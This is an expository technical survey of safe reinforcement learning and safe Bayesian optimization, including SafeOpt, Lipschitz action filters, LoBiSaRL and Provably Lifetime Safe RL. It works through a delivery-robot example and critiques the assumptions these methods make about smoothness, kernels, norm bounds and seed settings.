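SafeOpt uses two assumptions about smoothness, L and the kernel. One can drop L and certify a setting whenever the upper end of its own cost interval is below b, but safety then depends entirely on the kernel. Sui and colleagues mention this as a practical option, and *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* works directly from the Gaussian process to avoid an additional critical parameter. In the example, this might certify 12 km/h if the model predicted that the cost levels off.

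Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2023), in *A computationally lightweight safe learning algorithm*, do the opposite and keep L but drop the Gaussian process. They estimate the cost at a setting by a weighted average of all tests within a radius λ of it. The error is then at most

L · λ + a noise term that shrinks as nearby tests accumulate.

The first part comes from the continuity step again, because a test within distance λ of the setting can differ from it by at most L · λ. With L = 2, λ = 0.5 km/h, a noise level of 5 seconds per delivery and 400 deliveries at the speed in question, this part is 1.0 and the noise term is about 1.2 at 95% confidence, so the total error is at most 2.2. More deliveries would reduce the noise term, but the 1.0 stays unless the engineers choose a smaller λ, which leaves fewer tests to average.

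The weighted average's main advantage over a Gaussian process is speed. A Gaussian process's computing time grows with the cube of the number of tests, so ten times as many tests take a thousand times as long. The weighted average's computing time grows only logarithmically if the computer can prepare the data in advance. On a simulated robot arm that had to reach a point without hitting an obstacle, Baumann and colleagues' method explored about as much of the safe region as SafeOpt did in 410 episodes, with much less computation. Baumann and colleagues also argue that engineers will find it easier to put an upper bound on L than on the abstract measure of size that Gaussian process proofs require.

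The engineers can choose the delivery robot's top speed but not the weather. Berkenkamp and colleagues call conditions that can't be chosen "contexts", and multiply the kernel over the chosen parameters by another kernel over contexts. Two tests are then strongly related only if both the speeds and the weather are similar. In experiments with a quadrotor, a small four-rotor aircraft, they used this to transfer knowledge from one flying speed to another. From many tests in light rain, the engineers could learn something about heavy rain, but little about ice. On the first icy morning, the robot would have to stay in the depot unless they already knew a speed that was safe on ice.

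The settings in these examples are physical, but the same search also works on a number given to a trained policy as input. Provably Lifetime Safe RL uses it to choose the return the policy should aim for.

### Filtering actions while the robot drives

SafeOpt certifies a setting for an entire delivery, whereas *MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems* (Kostelac, Wang and Jamshidnejad, 2025) applies continuity to individual actions. During training, its method uses model predictive control, which plans a few steps ahead with a model of the system, to find actions that keep the system within its limits. It stores these as verified transitions, each with a state, an action and the safe state that followed.

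In deployment, the system will usually be in a state that isn't in the store. The filter looks up the nearest stored states and averages their actions, with more weight on closer ones. For each neighbour, it then bounds how far the next state could be from the neighbour's verified next state:

deviation ≤ (1 + T · L_x) · (difference in state) + T · L_u · (difference in action).

T is the length of a time step, and L_x and L_u are the largest rates at which the system's motion changes with the state and the action, respectively. Each neighbour's margin is the distance from its verified next state to the edge of the safe region. The filter allows the averaged action only if the deviation for every neighbour is smaller than that neighbour's margin. Otherwise it uses a cautious default or retrains for the current state.

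Suppose the delivery robot has to stay at least 0.3 m from the kerb. In a stored transition, it ended up 0.9 m from the kerb, a margin of 0.6 m. The robot is now 0.1 m from the stored starting position, and the averaged steering angle differs from the stored one by 2 degrees. With T = 1 second, L_x = 0.5 per second and L_u = 0.05 m/s per degree, the deviation is at most 1.5 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.25 m. This is less than the margin, so the filter allows the action. If the robot were 0.4 m from the stored position, the bound would be 0.7 m, which exceeds the margin, and the filter would fall back.

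Averaging could be dangerous without the check on deviation. Suppose the robot approaches a lamp post and the store contains two safe transitions, one that steers 20 degrees left and one that steers 20 degrees right. Their average steers straight into the post. The filter rejects this action because it differs from each stored action by 20 degrees, which allows a deviation of 1 m, more than the 0.6 m margin.

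The inequality assumes that the same disturbance acts on the current step and the stored one. If a stronger gust hits the robot than in the stored transition, the two next states can differ by more than the inequality allows. Kostelac and colleagues keep only transitions that stayed safe under representative disturbances, but the inequality still has no term for the difference between disturbances. They also estimate L_x and L_u at every step by calculating how the system would respond to a tiny change. This requires some model of the system's motion, although they describe the filter as working without one.

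Each check also covers only the next step. The inequality doesn't guarantee that the robot will find an allowed action in the state it reaches, so safety over a whole delivery depends on whether the fallback is safe, and stopping isn't always safe.

They tested the whole system on a simulated flexible aircraft wing in turbulence. Over 1,000 runs, the wing's largest vertical displacement averaged 6.9 mm, compared with 8.0 mm under model predictive control alone and 8.1 mm under reinforcement learning alone. These figures measure how well the wing was controlled but not how often the filter rejected an action, so they are weak evidence about the filter itself.

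### Staying close to a cautious policy

A robot can also pass every one-step check and end up somewhere with no safe action left, as at the blind corner. Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto (2024) address this in *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* with LoBiSaRL, an algorithm that checks before each action whether the agent can stay safe until the end of the episode.

In LoBiSaRL, the agent learns only whether each step was safe or unsafe. The method assumes that each state-action pair has a hidden safety score f, and that the chance of a safe step is given by the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−f)). A score of 0 means a 50% chance, and a score of 8.5 means about 99.98%. The score is a weighted sum of known, Lipschitz continuous features, so similar pairs have similar scores.

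To bound future scores, the algorithm uses a known cautious policy, for example driving slowly at constant speed. It assumes that the state changes by at most a fixed distance per step under this policy, and by more the further the agent's action is from the cautious one. Let x_t be the distance between the agent's action and the cautious action at step t. Between step t and the final step T, the score can then fall by at most

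L₁ · { L₂ · (T − t) + (L₃ − 1) · x_t + L₃ · (x_{t+1} + … + x_{T−1}) + x_T }.

The L₂ term is the drift that even the cautious policy can't prevent. The x_t term is the effect of the current action. The remaining terms come from later departures from the cautious policy, so they are zero if the agent drives cautiously from the next step on. An action is therefore allowed if the lowest plausible current score, minus the drift and the effect of that action, is still at least z, the score the agent needs at every step.

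Suppose the robot has 50 steps left and should complete them all safely with 99% probability, so each step needs a score of z = 8.5. Suppose also that the lowest plausible score is now 12, with L₁ = 1, L₂ = 0.02 and L₃ = 3.5. The drift is 50 × 0.02 = 1, which leaves 12 − 1 − 8.5 = 2.5 for the current action. Since L₃ − 1 is 2.5, the robot can depart from the cautious action by one unit, say 1 km/h, if it then returns to cautious driving.

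The 99% comes from multiplying the chance of a safe step by itself 50 times. The theorem as printed uses the chance of an unsafe step instead, apparently by mistake.

In simulation, LoBiSaRL took no unsafe actions on 100 random 20-by-20 grids, in episodes of 50 steps. A comparable algorithm that checked only the current step took 3.3 unsafe actions on average. LoBiSaRL earned 76% of the reward of an agent that ignored safety, compared with 86% for the one-step algorithm. The researchers generated each square's safety from the same kind of model that LoBiSaRL assumes.

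The bound is much less useful over longer episodes because the drift grows with every remaining step. At the start of a half-hour delivery, the drift would be 1,800 × 0.02 = 36, so with a current score of 12 the robot couldn't certify any action, including the cautious one. The robot's state also includes the positions of people nearby, so the drift has to allow for their movement. Even if the robot stands still, a cyclist beside it may move several metres in a second.

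"Long-term" here means to the end of the episode. A 1% lifetime risk allows a failure probability of 5.6 in 10 billion per step, which corresponds to a score of 21.3 on the logistic curve, compared with 12.1 for a 1% risk in a single delivery. No feasible trial could observe failures as rare as the lifetime limit requires, even though the two scores look close. The engineers would have to infer the failure rate from the shape of the curve, which they could check only where failures are common enough to count.

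## A guarantee from learning to operation: Provably Lifetime Safe RL

Wachi and colleagues apply this kind of search to a trained policy instead of a physical setting such as top speed. In their method, Provably Lifetime Safe RL (PLS), engineers train a policy on recorded episodes without running the robot. The policy takes a target reward and a target safety cost as inputs. The engineers then try pairs of targets in the real environment, using only pairs they have certified as safe, and deploy the robot with the best pair they find.

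The delivery robot's safety cost is again the number of seconds it moves within half a metre of a person, and the limit is b = 20 per delivery.

### A policy with targets as inputs

PLS trains its policy by return-conditioned supervised learning. Suppose the engineers have records of n deliveries by an earlier controller. For each step of each record, they total the reward and, separately, the safety cost from that step to the end of the delivery. They train a neural network to predict the recorded action from the recent history and these two totals. Wachi and colleagues use the network from *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023). This network has the same basic architecture as large language models.

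Nobody knows the total reward and cost of a new delivery in advance, so the owner sets a target for each. As the robot drives, the program subtracts the reward and cost so far from these targets and gives the network what remains.

With unlimited data and a perfect network, the trained policy would be

P(action | situation, target) = P(action | situation) · P(target | situation, action) / P(target | situation),

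where all the probabilities on the right describe the earlier controller. The policy copies that controller but favours actions that more often led to the target. Suppose the controller turned onto the main road 70% of the time and into a side street 30% of the time. If 10% of the main-road trips ended with the target totals, and 40% of the side-street trips did, the new policy picks the side street with probability 0.3 × 0.4 / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1), or 63%.

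Some pairs of targets are impossible to meet together, such as a very high reward with no close passes. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* adds such pairs to the training data and matches each one with the safe recorded episode that had the highest reward. This trains the network to miss the reward target rather than the safety target when it can't meet both.

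### Why the actual cost misses the target

The formula doesn't separate the effect of the robot's choices from luck. Suppose half the recorded trips went through the market and half through side streets, all with the same reward. A market trip had a cost of 5 seconds when the market was quiet and 45 when it was crowded, and quiet and crowded days were equally likely. A side-street trip always had a cost of 15. If the owner asks for a cost of 5, the only matching records are market trips on quiet days, so the robot goes through the market every time. Its expected cost is 25, which is over the limit. If the owner had asked for 15, the robot would have taken the side streets and met the target exactly.

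The network may also be unable to represent the ideal policy, and its training data are finite. Wachi and colleagues' first theorem combines these sources of error. Write z for the pair of targets and J(π_z) for the pair of actual expected totals. Then

J(π_z) = z + (H²/√n) · F(z) + a small bias + an error that vanishes faster than 1/√n.

F is a random curve drawn from a Gaussian process with mean zero, and it arises because the data are finite. With many records, the errors in the network's parameters are approximately normal, by a version of the central limit theorem. Small parameter errors shift the expected reward and cost roughly in proportion, so the misses at any set of targets are jointly normal, which is the definition of a Gaussian process. The curve is smooth if the network's output changes smoothly with the target.

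F is random because it depends on which deliveries happened to be recorded. Once training is over, F is a fixed curve, and the engineers can measure it by running the robot. If a target of 20 produces a cost of 26 and a target of 15 produces a cost of 19, they can set the target to 15.

The bias is small only under several assumptions:

- **Near-deterministic transitions.** The same action in the same state almost always has the same result. The market breaks this assumption.
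- **Coverage.** The records must include episodes with totals near the target. The bound on the bias is inversely proportional to how common they are.
- **Continuity.** If rewards or costs are noisy, the frequency of recorded totals must not change abruptly near the target.
- **Realizability.** Some setting of the network's parameters must come close to the ideal policy.

The error that surprises can cause grows with the square of the episode length. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) proved an earlier result of this kind. If each step has a chance ε of an unexpected outcome, the chance of at least one in H steps is at most H · ε. One surprise can change the total by at most H, so the expected error is at most H² · ε. Wachi and colleagues' bound has an extra factor of at least 2. For the bound to be under one second in a delivery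 of 1,800 steps, there could be at most one surprise in 6.5 million steps, or one in 3,600 deliveries, but a pedestrian probably surprises the robot every few minutes.

Their bound on this part of the bias also assumes that the recorded totals are spread over a continuous range, so it doesn't apply to a cost counted in whole numbers, such as collisions or seconds. The 2022 result covers whole numbers but doesn't allow for noisy rewards.

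Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, derive a similar bound for the same kind of policy. The bound is proportional to (1/α + 2) · H², where α is the chance that the earlier controller would hit the target totals. If one record in ten matches, the factor in brackets is 12, and if one in a thousand matches, it is about 1,000. They conclude that just asking for high reward and low cost is unreliable when few recorded episodes had both. They therefore change the training, giving more weight to the better episodes and adding a penalty on cost, whereas PLS leaves the training as it is and corrects the targets by measurement.

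These bounds are far too loose for an owner to predict what the delivery robot will do. Even the coefficient of F, H²/√n, is 32,400 with 10,000 recorded deliveries, although F itself may be tiny. The theorem's practical use is to justify modelling the miss as a Gaussian process.

### The search and its confidence intervals

PLS searches in two stages, like the algorithm in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018):

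1. It starts from a pair of targets already known to be safe.
2. It runs the policy with one pair for a batch of episodes, 20 in the experiments, and uses the average reward and cost to update two Gaussian processes.
3. It extends the certified set by the continuity step. It next tests the certified pair with the widest cost interval, among those that might still extend the set.
4. Once none of those intervals is wider than a chosen tolerance, it stops expanding. It then tests whichever certified pair has the highest optimistic reward.
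5. It keeps the final pair for the rest of the robot's service.

SafeOpt balances reward and expansion in every round, whereas PLS finishes the expansion before optimizing reward. PLS needs few tests because it searches over only two numbers. Thirty rounds would take 600 deliveries, or 6% of the robot's working life.

The safety of the search depends on the cost intervals, μ ± α · σ. In round j, with |Z| candidate pairs, the multiplier is

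α_j = √( 2 · ln( |Z| · π² · j² / (6Δ) ) ).

Here π is the circle constant. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, derived this multiplier from the union bound. If the Gaussian process is the right model, the true cost at a given pair is normally distributed around μ with standard deviation σ. A normal variable lies more than α standard deviations from its mean with probability at most e^(−α²/2). Substituting α_j gives a failure probability for one pair in one round of at most

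6Δ / (π² · j² · |Z|).

There are |Z| pairs, so the chance that any interval fails in round j is at most 6Δ/(π²j²). This same schedule, which would be odd as a limit on physical risk, adds up to Δ over all rounds.

With 100 pairs and Δ = 0.05, the first round may use up to 0.03 of the 0.05, and the tenth only 0.0003. Going from 100 candidate pairs to 10,000 raises the first multiplier only from 4.0 to 5.0.

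SafeOpt's formula gave a multiplier of about 210 for a similar confidence level. The multipliers differ because SafeOpt's intervals have to hold for any function below a certain complexity, while Srinivas and colleagues' formula above assumes the function is drawn at random from a known Gaussian process. Wachi and colleagues need their first theorem to argue that the robot's cost is drawn this way.

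The argument has gaps. The theorem shows that F is a Gaussian process, but the actual cost also includes the bias, which is not part of F. The kernel of F depends on unknown properties of the trained network, and the experiments use a standard kernel with preset parameters instead. The proof also requires the network to have a single best setting of its parameters. Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that this seems restrictive for a large network, and suggest adding a tiny penalty during training to enforce it.

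### The safety theorem

The second theorem concerns the pair z_j that PLS uses in each round j. If the multipliers follow the formula and PLS chooses only certified pairs, then

P( J_g(π_{z_j}) ≤ b for every j ) ≥ 1 − Δ.

The guarantee holds because, with probability at least 1 − Δ, every interval contains the true cost, and the continuity step then certifies only pairs whose true cost is at most b.

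Training is safe because it uses only existing records and the robot doesn't move. In operation, the robot keeps using a certified pair, so its policy no longer changes. As long as the environment also stays the same, whether J_g is within the limit doesn't change between the first delivery and the ten-thousandth, so Δ doesn't grow with the length of service.

The theorem assumes at least one safe pair to start from. Wachi and colleagues call this assumption mild because one can choose small targets. In the market example, however, a target of 5 was unsafe and 15 was safe, so an engineer who chose the lowest target out of caution would have broken the limit from the first delivery. The engineer wouldn't catch the mistake in a few test runs at a closed site unless the site had a market.

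A third theorem shows that, after enough tests, PLS finds a pair of targets whose reward is within a chosen margin of the best pair it can safely reach. This theorem also holds with probability at least 1 − Δ, so both guarantees hold together with probability at least 1 − 2Δ. But Wachi and colleagues point out that even the best pair may produce a mediocre policy. If the earlier controller never used a shortcut through the park, adjusting the two targets is unlikely to make the robot discover it.

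### The experiments

Wachi and colleagues tested PLS on nine simulated locomotion tasks, in which ant-like robots, cars, drones and walking figures had to run or circle while keeping safety cost within a limit of 20 per episode. They compared PLS with six methods that also learn from recorded data, and ran each method five times.

PLS was the only method with an average cost within the limit on all nine tasks. On seven of them, it also had the highest reward among the methods that stayed within the limit. The other methods exceeded the limit on one to eight tasks each. CPQ, the one that exceeded it on only one task, often did so little that it earned almost no reward.

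The most informative comparison is with the constrained decision transformer alone, because PLS uses the same kind of policy. The only difference is that the plain version has fixed targets, namely the highest reward in the data and a cost equal to the limit. In this table, a cost of 1 is exactly at the limit, and a reward of 1 equals the best recorded episode:

| Task | Fixed targets: reward, cost | PLS: reward, cost | CPQ: reward, cost |
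|---|---|---|---|
| Ant-Circle | 0.47, 2.23 | 0.41, 0.77 | 0.00, 0.00 |
| Drone-Circle | 0.60, 1.12 | 0.59, 0.90 | −0.26, 0.14 |
| Hopper-Velocity | 0.68, 0.12 | 0.83, 0.42 | 0.20, 3.06 |

On Ant-Circle, the fixed targets specified a cost of 20, but the actual cost was about 45. The search reduced it to about 15 with little loss of reward. On Hopper-Velocity, the fixed targets left most of the permitted cost unused, and the search found a pair of targets that earned more reward. The other seven tasks showed no large differences. The two versions earned nearly the same reward on them, and the fixed targets exceeded the cost limit only on Drone-Circle.

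When the limit was raised to 40, PLS again stayed within it on every task, using the same trained policies with new targets. CPQ and some of the other methods would need a newly trained policy for each limit.

The comparison favours PLS in one respect, because only PLS could run test episodes in the environment before its final evaluation. An engineer using the plain version could also notice a cost of 45 and lower the target by hand. Comparing PLS with that procedure would have shown how much the Gaussian processes add.

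Costs also varied around the averages. On Drone-Run, PLS had a mean cost of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.44, so one of the five runs may have exceeded the limit. Wachi and colleagues write that a small number of unsafe deployments may occur, because the guarantee is probabilistic and an accurate Gaussian process isn't always feasible. They report that when PLS broke the limit during the search, it quickly recovered. Some of these cases may not have been real violations, since a batch of 20 episodes can have an average cost above 20 by chance even if the expected cost is below 20.

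The experiments set L to zero. Taken literally, this means that cost doesn't change with the targets, so certifying one pair would certify every other. Presumably the program dropped L and used each pair's own interval, so the results don't test the continuity step in the theorem. It is also unclear whether anyone could know the right L for a trained policy.

PLS would also work poorly for rare harms such as collisions, because nearly all the measurements would be zero, and the model assumes normally distributed noise.

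### What "lifetime" covers

PLS is lifetime safe only in the episode-wise sense. This improves on methods that are safe only once they have finished learning, but it doesn't mean that the robot will probably complete its whole deployment without harming anyone.

Over 10,000 deliveries, the theorem permits an expected total of N · b = 200,000 seconds of driving too close to people, or about 56 hours. It doesn't cover how many of those seconds end in an accident. If one in ten million of those seconds led to a death, the chance of at least one death over the robot's life would be about 2%, twice what the council accepts. The engineers could correct this by halving b, but they would need to know the one-in-ten-million figure, which PLS doesn't measure.

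Δ is again the chance that the guarantee fails, not the chance of an accident. Suppose 100 towns each record their own data, train their own policy and run their own search with Δ = 0.05. On average, up to five towns would exceed the limit at some point. Robots in the other towns would stay within the limit but could still cause as much harm as it allows. If one town instead installs the same policy and targets in 300 robots, there is up to a 5% chance that all 300 exceed the limit.

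Because the theorem puts no ceiling on the cost when it fails, a small Δ can still dominate the expected total. A delivery can cost at most 1,800 seconds, so the guaranteed bound over the robot's life is

0.95 × 200,000 + 0.05 × 18,000,000 = 1,090,000 seconds.

More than four-fifths of this comes from the 5% of cases where the guarantee fails. The bound is very pessimistic, since a failed search would more likely end at a cost of 22 than 1,800. Still, the engineers have little reason to choose Δ = 0.05, because lowering it to 0.001 reduces the bound to about 218,000 seconds and raises the first multiplier only from 4.0 to 4.9.

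The guarantee also starts only after data collection, so it excludes any harm the earlier controller did during thousands of deliveries on real streets. The need for coverage makes this worse, because a policy can reliably aim for a safety cost near 20 only if the records include deliveries with costs near that level. Using years of existing records from human drivers adds nothing to the harm already done, but a company that sends out a robot specifically to collect data should count those deliveries as part of the deployment.

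SOOPER, the algorithm in the later paper *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, starts from a cautious policy, which engineers could obtain by a method like PLS, and keeps learning while it operates. Before each action, it adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost of taking that action and then following the cautious policy. If the sum reaches the limit, it takes the cautious policy's action instead. Unlike PLS, SOOPER provably approaches the best policy that meets the limit. However, it resets its running total of cost to zero at the start of each episode, so its guarantee also applies only per episode.

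PLS could be adapted to a lifetime budget more easily than most methods, because its policy can change behaviour without retraining. The cost intervals don't depend on b. If they hold, the same measurements certify a pair for any limit below b that is still above the upper end of its interval. Suppose the owner has a lifetime budget of 150,000 seconds, and the robot's first 2,000 deliveries use 19 seconds each. That leaves 112,000 seconds for 8,000 deliveries, or 14 each. The owner could switch to a pair whose interval ends at 12, with no new tests and no increase in Δ.

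## The premises behind continuity guarantees

Switching the robot to another certified setting without new tests is safe only if the certificate is right. SafeOpt and PLS certify settings by much the same argument, which has seven premises:

1. The expected safety cost changes gradually with the setting.
2. The engineers know a number L at least as large as the cost's fastest rate of change.
3. With probability at least 1 − Δ, every confidence interval contains the true cost.
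4. The seed set is safe.
5. The best safe settings connect to the seed set through other safe settings.
6. The measured cost captures the harm that the owner wants to limit.
7. The distance between two settings reflects the differences that affect safety.

Connectedness doesn't affect safety. If it fails, the robot only misses a better setting. The owner can conclude that a certified setting does little harm only if the other six premises all hold.

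### 1. The cost changes gradually

Robots contain many abrupt switches. Suppose the delivery robot detects people with one program at top speeds below 10 km/h and a slower program from 10 km/h up, and the expected cost jumps from 14 to 27 seconds at the switch. After the tests at 9 km/h, SafeOpt would still certify 10 and 11 km/h, even though the expected cost at both speeds would exceed the limit of 20 seconds.

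Braking also has a threshold. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 3 m/s², the robot needs 2.85 m to stop from 12 km/h and 3.26 m from 13 km/h. If a child steps out 3 m ahead, the robot stops in time at 12 km/h but hits the child at 13 km/h.

Averaging smooths out many of these jumps, because the guarantee is about expected cost and people step out at different distances. If every distance up to 10 m is equally likely, the share of people who step out too close for the robot to stop rises only from 28.5% at 12 km/h to 32.6% at 13 km/h. Averaging doesn't help with the software switch, which happens at the same top speed on every delivery. But the engineers know where that switch is, so they can split the range at 10 km/h and find a separate seed for each side.

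A continuous cost can still change too fast for continuity to be useful. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, give the example of a system that multiplies its distance from a target by a fixed number at every step. The distance shrinks towards zero if that number is 0.9999 and grows without limit if it is 1.0001. After one delivery of 1,800 steps, a starting distance of 1 m becomes 0.84 m or 1.20 m, respectively. After 100,000 steps without a reset, it becomes less than a tenth of a millimetre or 22 km. An L large enough for one delivery can therefore be far too small for a long run.

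*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that relying on Lipschitz continuity of the costs, dynamics and policies can make the number of samples needed grow exponentially with the length of the run. If a small difference between two runs can grow by 1% a second, the bound after half an hour is 60 million times the original difference. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (2023) shows that in chaotic systems the return can be a fractal function of the policy's parameters, so rough at every scale that it has no finite Lipschitz constant, even locally. This can happen even in a deterministic environment.

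Tokmak and colleagues expect rough behaviour mainly in unsafe regions, which a safe search doesn't enter, so they measure smoothness only in small regions around the tested settings. This is reasonable well inside the safe region, but SafeOpt expands towards the edge, where measurements from the interior do little to predict a sudden drop in safety.

### 2. The engineers know L

A smooth kernel guarantees that a Lipschitz constant L exists, but it doesn't determine the value of L. Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that if the kernel is continuously differentiable, the functions it describes are Lipschitz continuous. But multiplying one of those functions by ten gives another function in the same family, with an L ten times as large.

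In the earlier example, with b = 20 and a tested bound of u = 14, assuming L = 2 certified a speed 3 km/h away. If the true L is 4, the cost at that speed could be as high as 14 + 4 × 3 = 26. A batch of 100 test deliveries could then exceed the limit by 600 seconds of driving too close to people.

Baumann and colleagues, who replaced the Gaussian process with a weighted average, write that one can generally approximate L from data. The robot's tests show how hard that is. The batches at 6 and 9 km/h averaged 11 and 14 seconds, a slope of 1 second per km/h. But the intervals around those averages, 9 to 13 and 12 to 16 seconds, allow a slope as high as 7/3, or about 2.3, which is more than the assumed 2.

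Neither batch covers higher speeds, where the slope is probably steeper. With the braking figures above, one more km/h adds about 0.29 m to the stopping distance at 8 km/h and 0.42 m at 13 km/h. Tests can show that L is too small, but they cannot confirm that it is large enough. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) add in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that tests to estimate L must themselves be safe, so the engineers would need a valid L before they could run them.

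The alternative is to choose a generous L from knowledge of the machine. Fiedler and colleagues defend this approach by arguing that a limit on the rate of change has a clear physical meaning and that control engineers have long worked with such limits. But a larger L slows exploration. Doubling L from 2 to 4 halves the reach of each test, so covering the same range across five settings takes 32 times as many tests. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) reports that engineers have used a method of this kind to tune a car's steering controller, but it describes finding an upper bound on L as "not trivial".

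### 3. The confidence intervals are valid

The kernel also defines a family of functions and a norm, a number for each function that measures how strongly it varies relative to the kernel's correlations. Suppose a kernel gives two nearby settings a variance of 1 each and a correlation of 0.9. A function that equals 0.3 at both settings can have a norm as low as 0.31, but one that equals 0.3 at one setting and −0.3 at the other has a norm of at least 1.34.

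The interval around the estimate is μ ± α · σ, as before. In the formula that Fiedler and colleagues recommend, α is the function's norm plus a term for measurement noise. The function is unknown, so its norm is too, and engineers have to supply an upper bound B. As with L, measurements can show that B is too low but not that it is high enough. Fiedler and colleagues went through the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and, except in trivial cases, found no way to derive a numerical upper bound from realistic knowledge about a system.

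In practice, researchers have usually just picked a multiplier. Fiedler and colleagues list published work that used 2, 3 or 4, and to their knowledge every implementation of SafeOpt before theirs relied on some such shortcut. To find out whether this is dangerous, they generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and ran each version of the algorithm 10,000 times on every function. Performance in this table is the share of the possible improvement over the safety threshold:

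| Basis for safety | Unsafe runs, all functions | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never got started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed multiplier of 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| B = 2.5, too low | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| B = 10, correct | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| B = 20, too high | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| L and a noise bound only | 0% | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

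On the worst of the 100 functions, 2,862 of 10,000 runs were unsafe with the fixed multiplier and 1,338 with the low B. On average, the low B produced fewer unsafe runs than the 1% its guarantee allowed. But the guarantee is supposed to hold for each function separately. The owner of a delivery robot has only one function, and if it resembles the worst one, a low average over the others doesn't make the robot safer.

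A wrong kernel had a similar effect. Safety violations became common when the kernel's length scale, which sets the distance over which the function is expected to vary, was four times the true value. Fiedler and colleagues report violations in 12.57% of all runs but in only 9.43% of runs on the worst function. At least one of these figures must be wrong, since the average can't exceed the worst case, but both are far above the 1% allowed.

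#### Overestimating the norm or estimating it

*Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) suggests that engineers who don't know the norm can overestimate it, which keeps the search safe but may slow it down. Fiedler and colleagues reply that engineers with no idea of the norm's size can't tell which estimates are conservative. Their table supports them, since doubling B from its correct value more than doubled the share of runs that never got started, to over two-thirds. An engineer would have to know the norm quite accurately for overestimation to be practical.

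Tokmak and colleagues estimate it from data instead. In each round, their algorithm does the following:

1. It generates 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements so far, allowing for noise.
2. It computes the norm of each one.
3. It sets B to roughly the 80th-largest of these norms, or higher if a neural network trained on artificial examples predicts a higher value.
4. It never lowers B from one round to the next.

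The estimate was too low for only two of 200 artificial test functions. On six simulated control tasks, the method stayed safe and improved the reward every time. SafeOpt often broke the limit when given a low guess for B, and usually explored little or stopped early when given a high one. The method also tuned a real pendulum controller over 30 rounds without an unsafe experiment.

But the proof requires a new premise, that the true function's norm comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can sample from nature's distribution, so they have in effect assumed a prior. Their 200 test functions were weighted sums of randomly placed kernels, just like the random functions used for the estimate, so the test couldn't show what happens when the prior is wrong. With their settings, the theorem guarantees safety with a probability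 of only 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%, and that guarantee itself holds with 99% confidence.

*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure SafeOpt is safe in practice while its safety depends on a numerical norm bound. Work on the problem continues, for example in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026).

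#### Dropping the norm

The last row of the table is an algorithm called LoSBO, which Fiedler and colleagues designed to do without B. If a test at setting z gives a measured cost y, and E is the largest possible measurement error, LoSBO certifies every setting z′ with

y + E + L · d(z, z′) ≤ b.

The Gaussian process only helps choose which certified setting to test next, so a bad kernel can waste tests without making them unsafe. If L and E are correct, the guarantee holds with certainty, not just with high probability.

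LoSBO's safety therefore depends heavily on L. In their experiments, Fiedler and colleagues computed L from the true function and added 10%, which nobody can do for a real robot. The noise bound is also a problem for the delivery robot. Its cost on a single delivery can be anything from 0 to 1,800 seconds, so the largest possible error in a batch average is far more than 20 seconds, and LoSBO could certify nothing. LoSBO suits measurements with small, bounded errors, such as a distance from a good sensor.

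#### Noise

Gaussian process intervals assume that large errors are very rare, though they don't require strictly bounded noise. Suppose most deliveries have an average cost of 12 seconds, but one in a hundred incurs another 900 because the robot gets caught in a crowd. The expected cost is 21, over the limit. A batch of 100 deliveries has a 37% chance of including no crowd at all. It would then show an average of about 12 with an interval of 10 to 14, giving the engineers no reason to suspect the setting.

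*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) extends the intervals to other kinds of noise. The engineers would still have to recognise that they need this extension, and only rare deliveries would show that they do.

### 4. The seed set is safe

Brogat-Motte and colleagues note that a single known safe setting is enough to start the search. Newer work, such as *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026), still assumes at least one. Berkenkamp and colleagues write that roboticists can often get safe settings from a simulation or knowledge of the field.

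A simulator can make an unsafe seed look safe. If simulated pedestrians step aside for the robot and real ones don't, a seed speed of 6 km/h might have a cost of 11 seconds in simulation and 25 on the street. The version of SafeOpt that Berkenkamp and colleagues analyse initially caps every seed's cost interval at the limit, and afterwards only narrows it. If a test then gives an interval of 23 to 27 seconds, which doesn't overlap the capped one, the algorithm has no step for that case. The engineers would have to notice and stop the search themselves.

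One advantage of the seed is that it is a single setting, so they can check it directly before the search starts. A hundred deliveries with an attendant walking beside the robot would be enough to tell 11 seconds from 25.

Another option is a seed so cautious that nobody doubts its safety. For a robot arm that has to reach a target, Baumann and colleagues suggest settings that barely move the arm. However, a very cautious seed makes the guarantee depend more on L. If the delivery robot stands still, its cost is 0, and an assumed L of 2 then certifies every speed up to 10 km/h before the robot has moved. If the true L is 4, the cost at 10 km/h could be 40.

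The cost also jumps at zero speed, because it counts only seconds in which the robot moves. People stand as close to a robot moving at 0.1 km/h as they do to a stationary one, and those seconds now count toward the cost. The engineers would do better to start from a slow speed they have tested.

### 5. Safe settings are connected

In the earlier example, the robot shook badly at 12 and 13 km/h but ran smoothly at 14, and SafeOpt could never get to 14. Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021), in *GoSafe*, trace this to the way SafeOpt runs a test. It picks a setting and then waits for the result, even though an engineer could watch the robot and intervene. Their algorithm uses that possibility. It has three stages:

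1. It runs SafeOpt from the normal starting state until it can expand no further.
2. It tests from other starting states, to learn from which states it can recover and with which settings.
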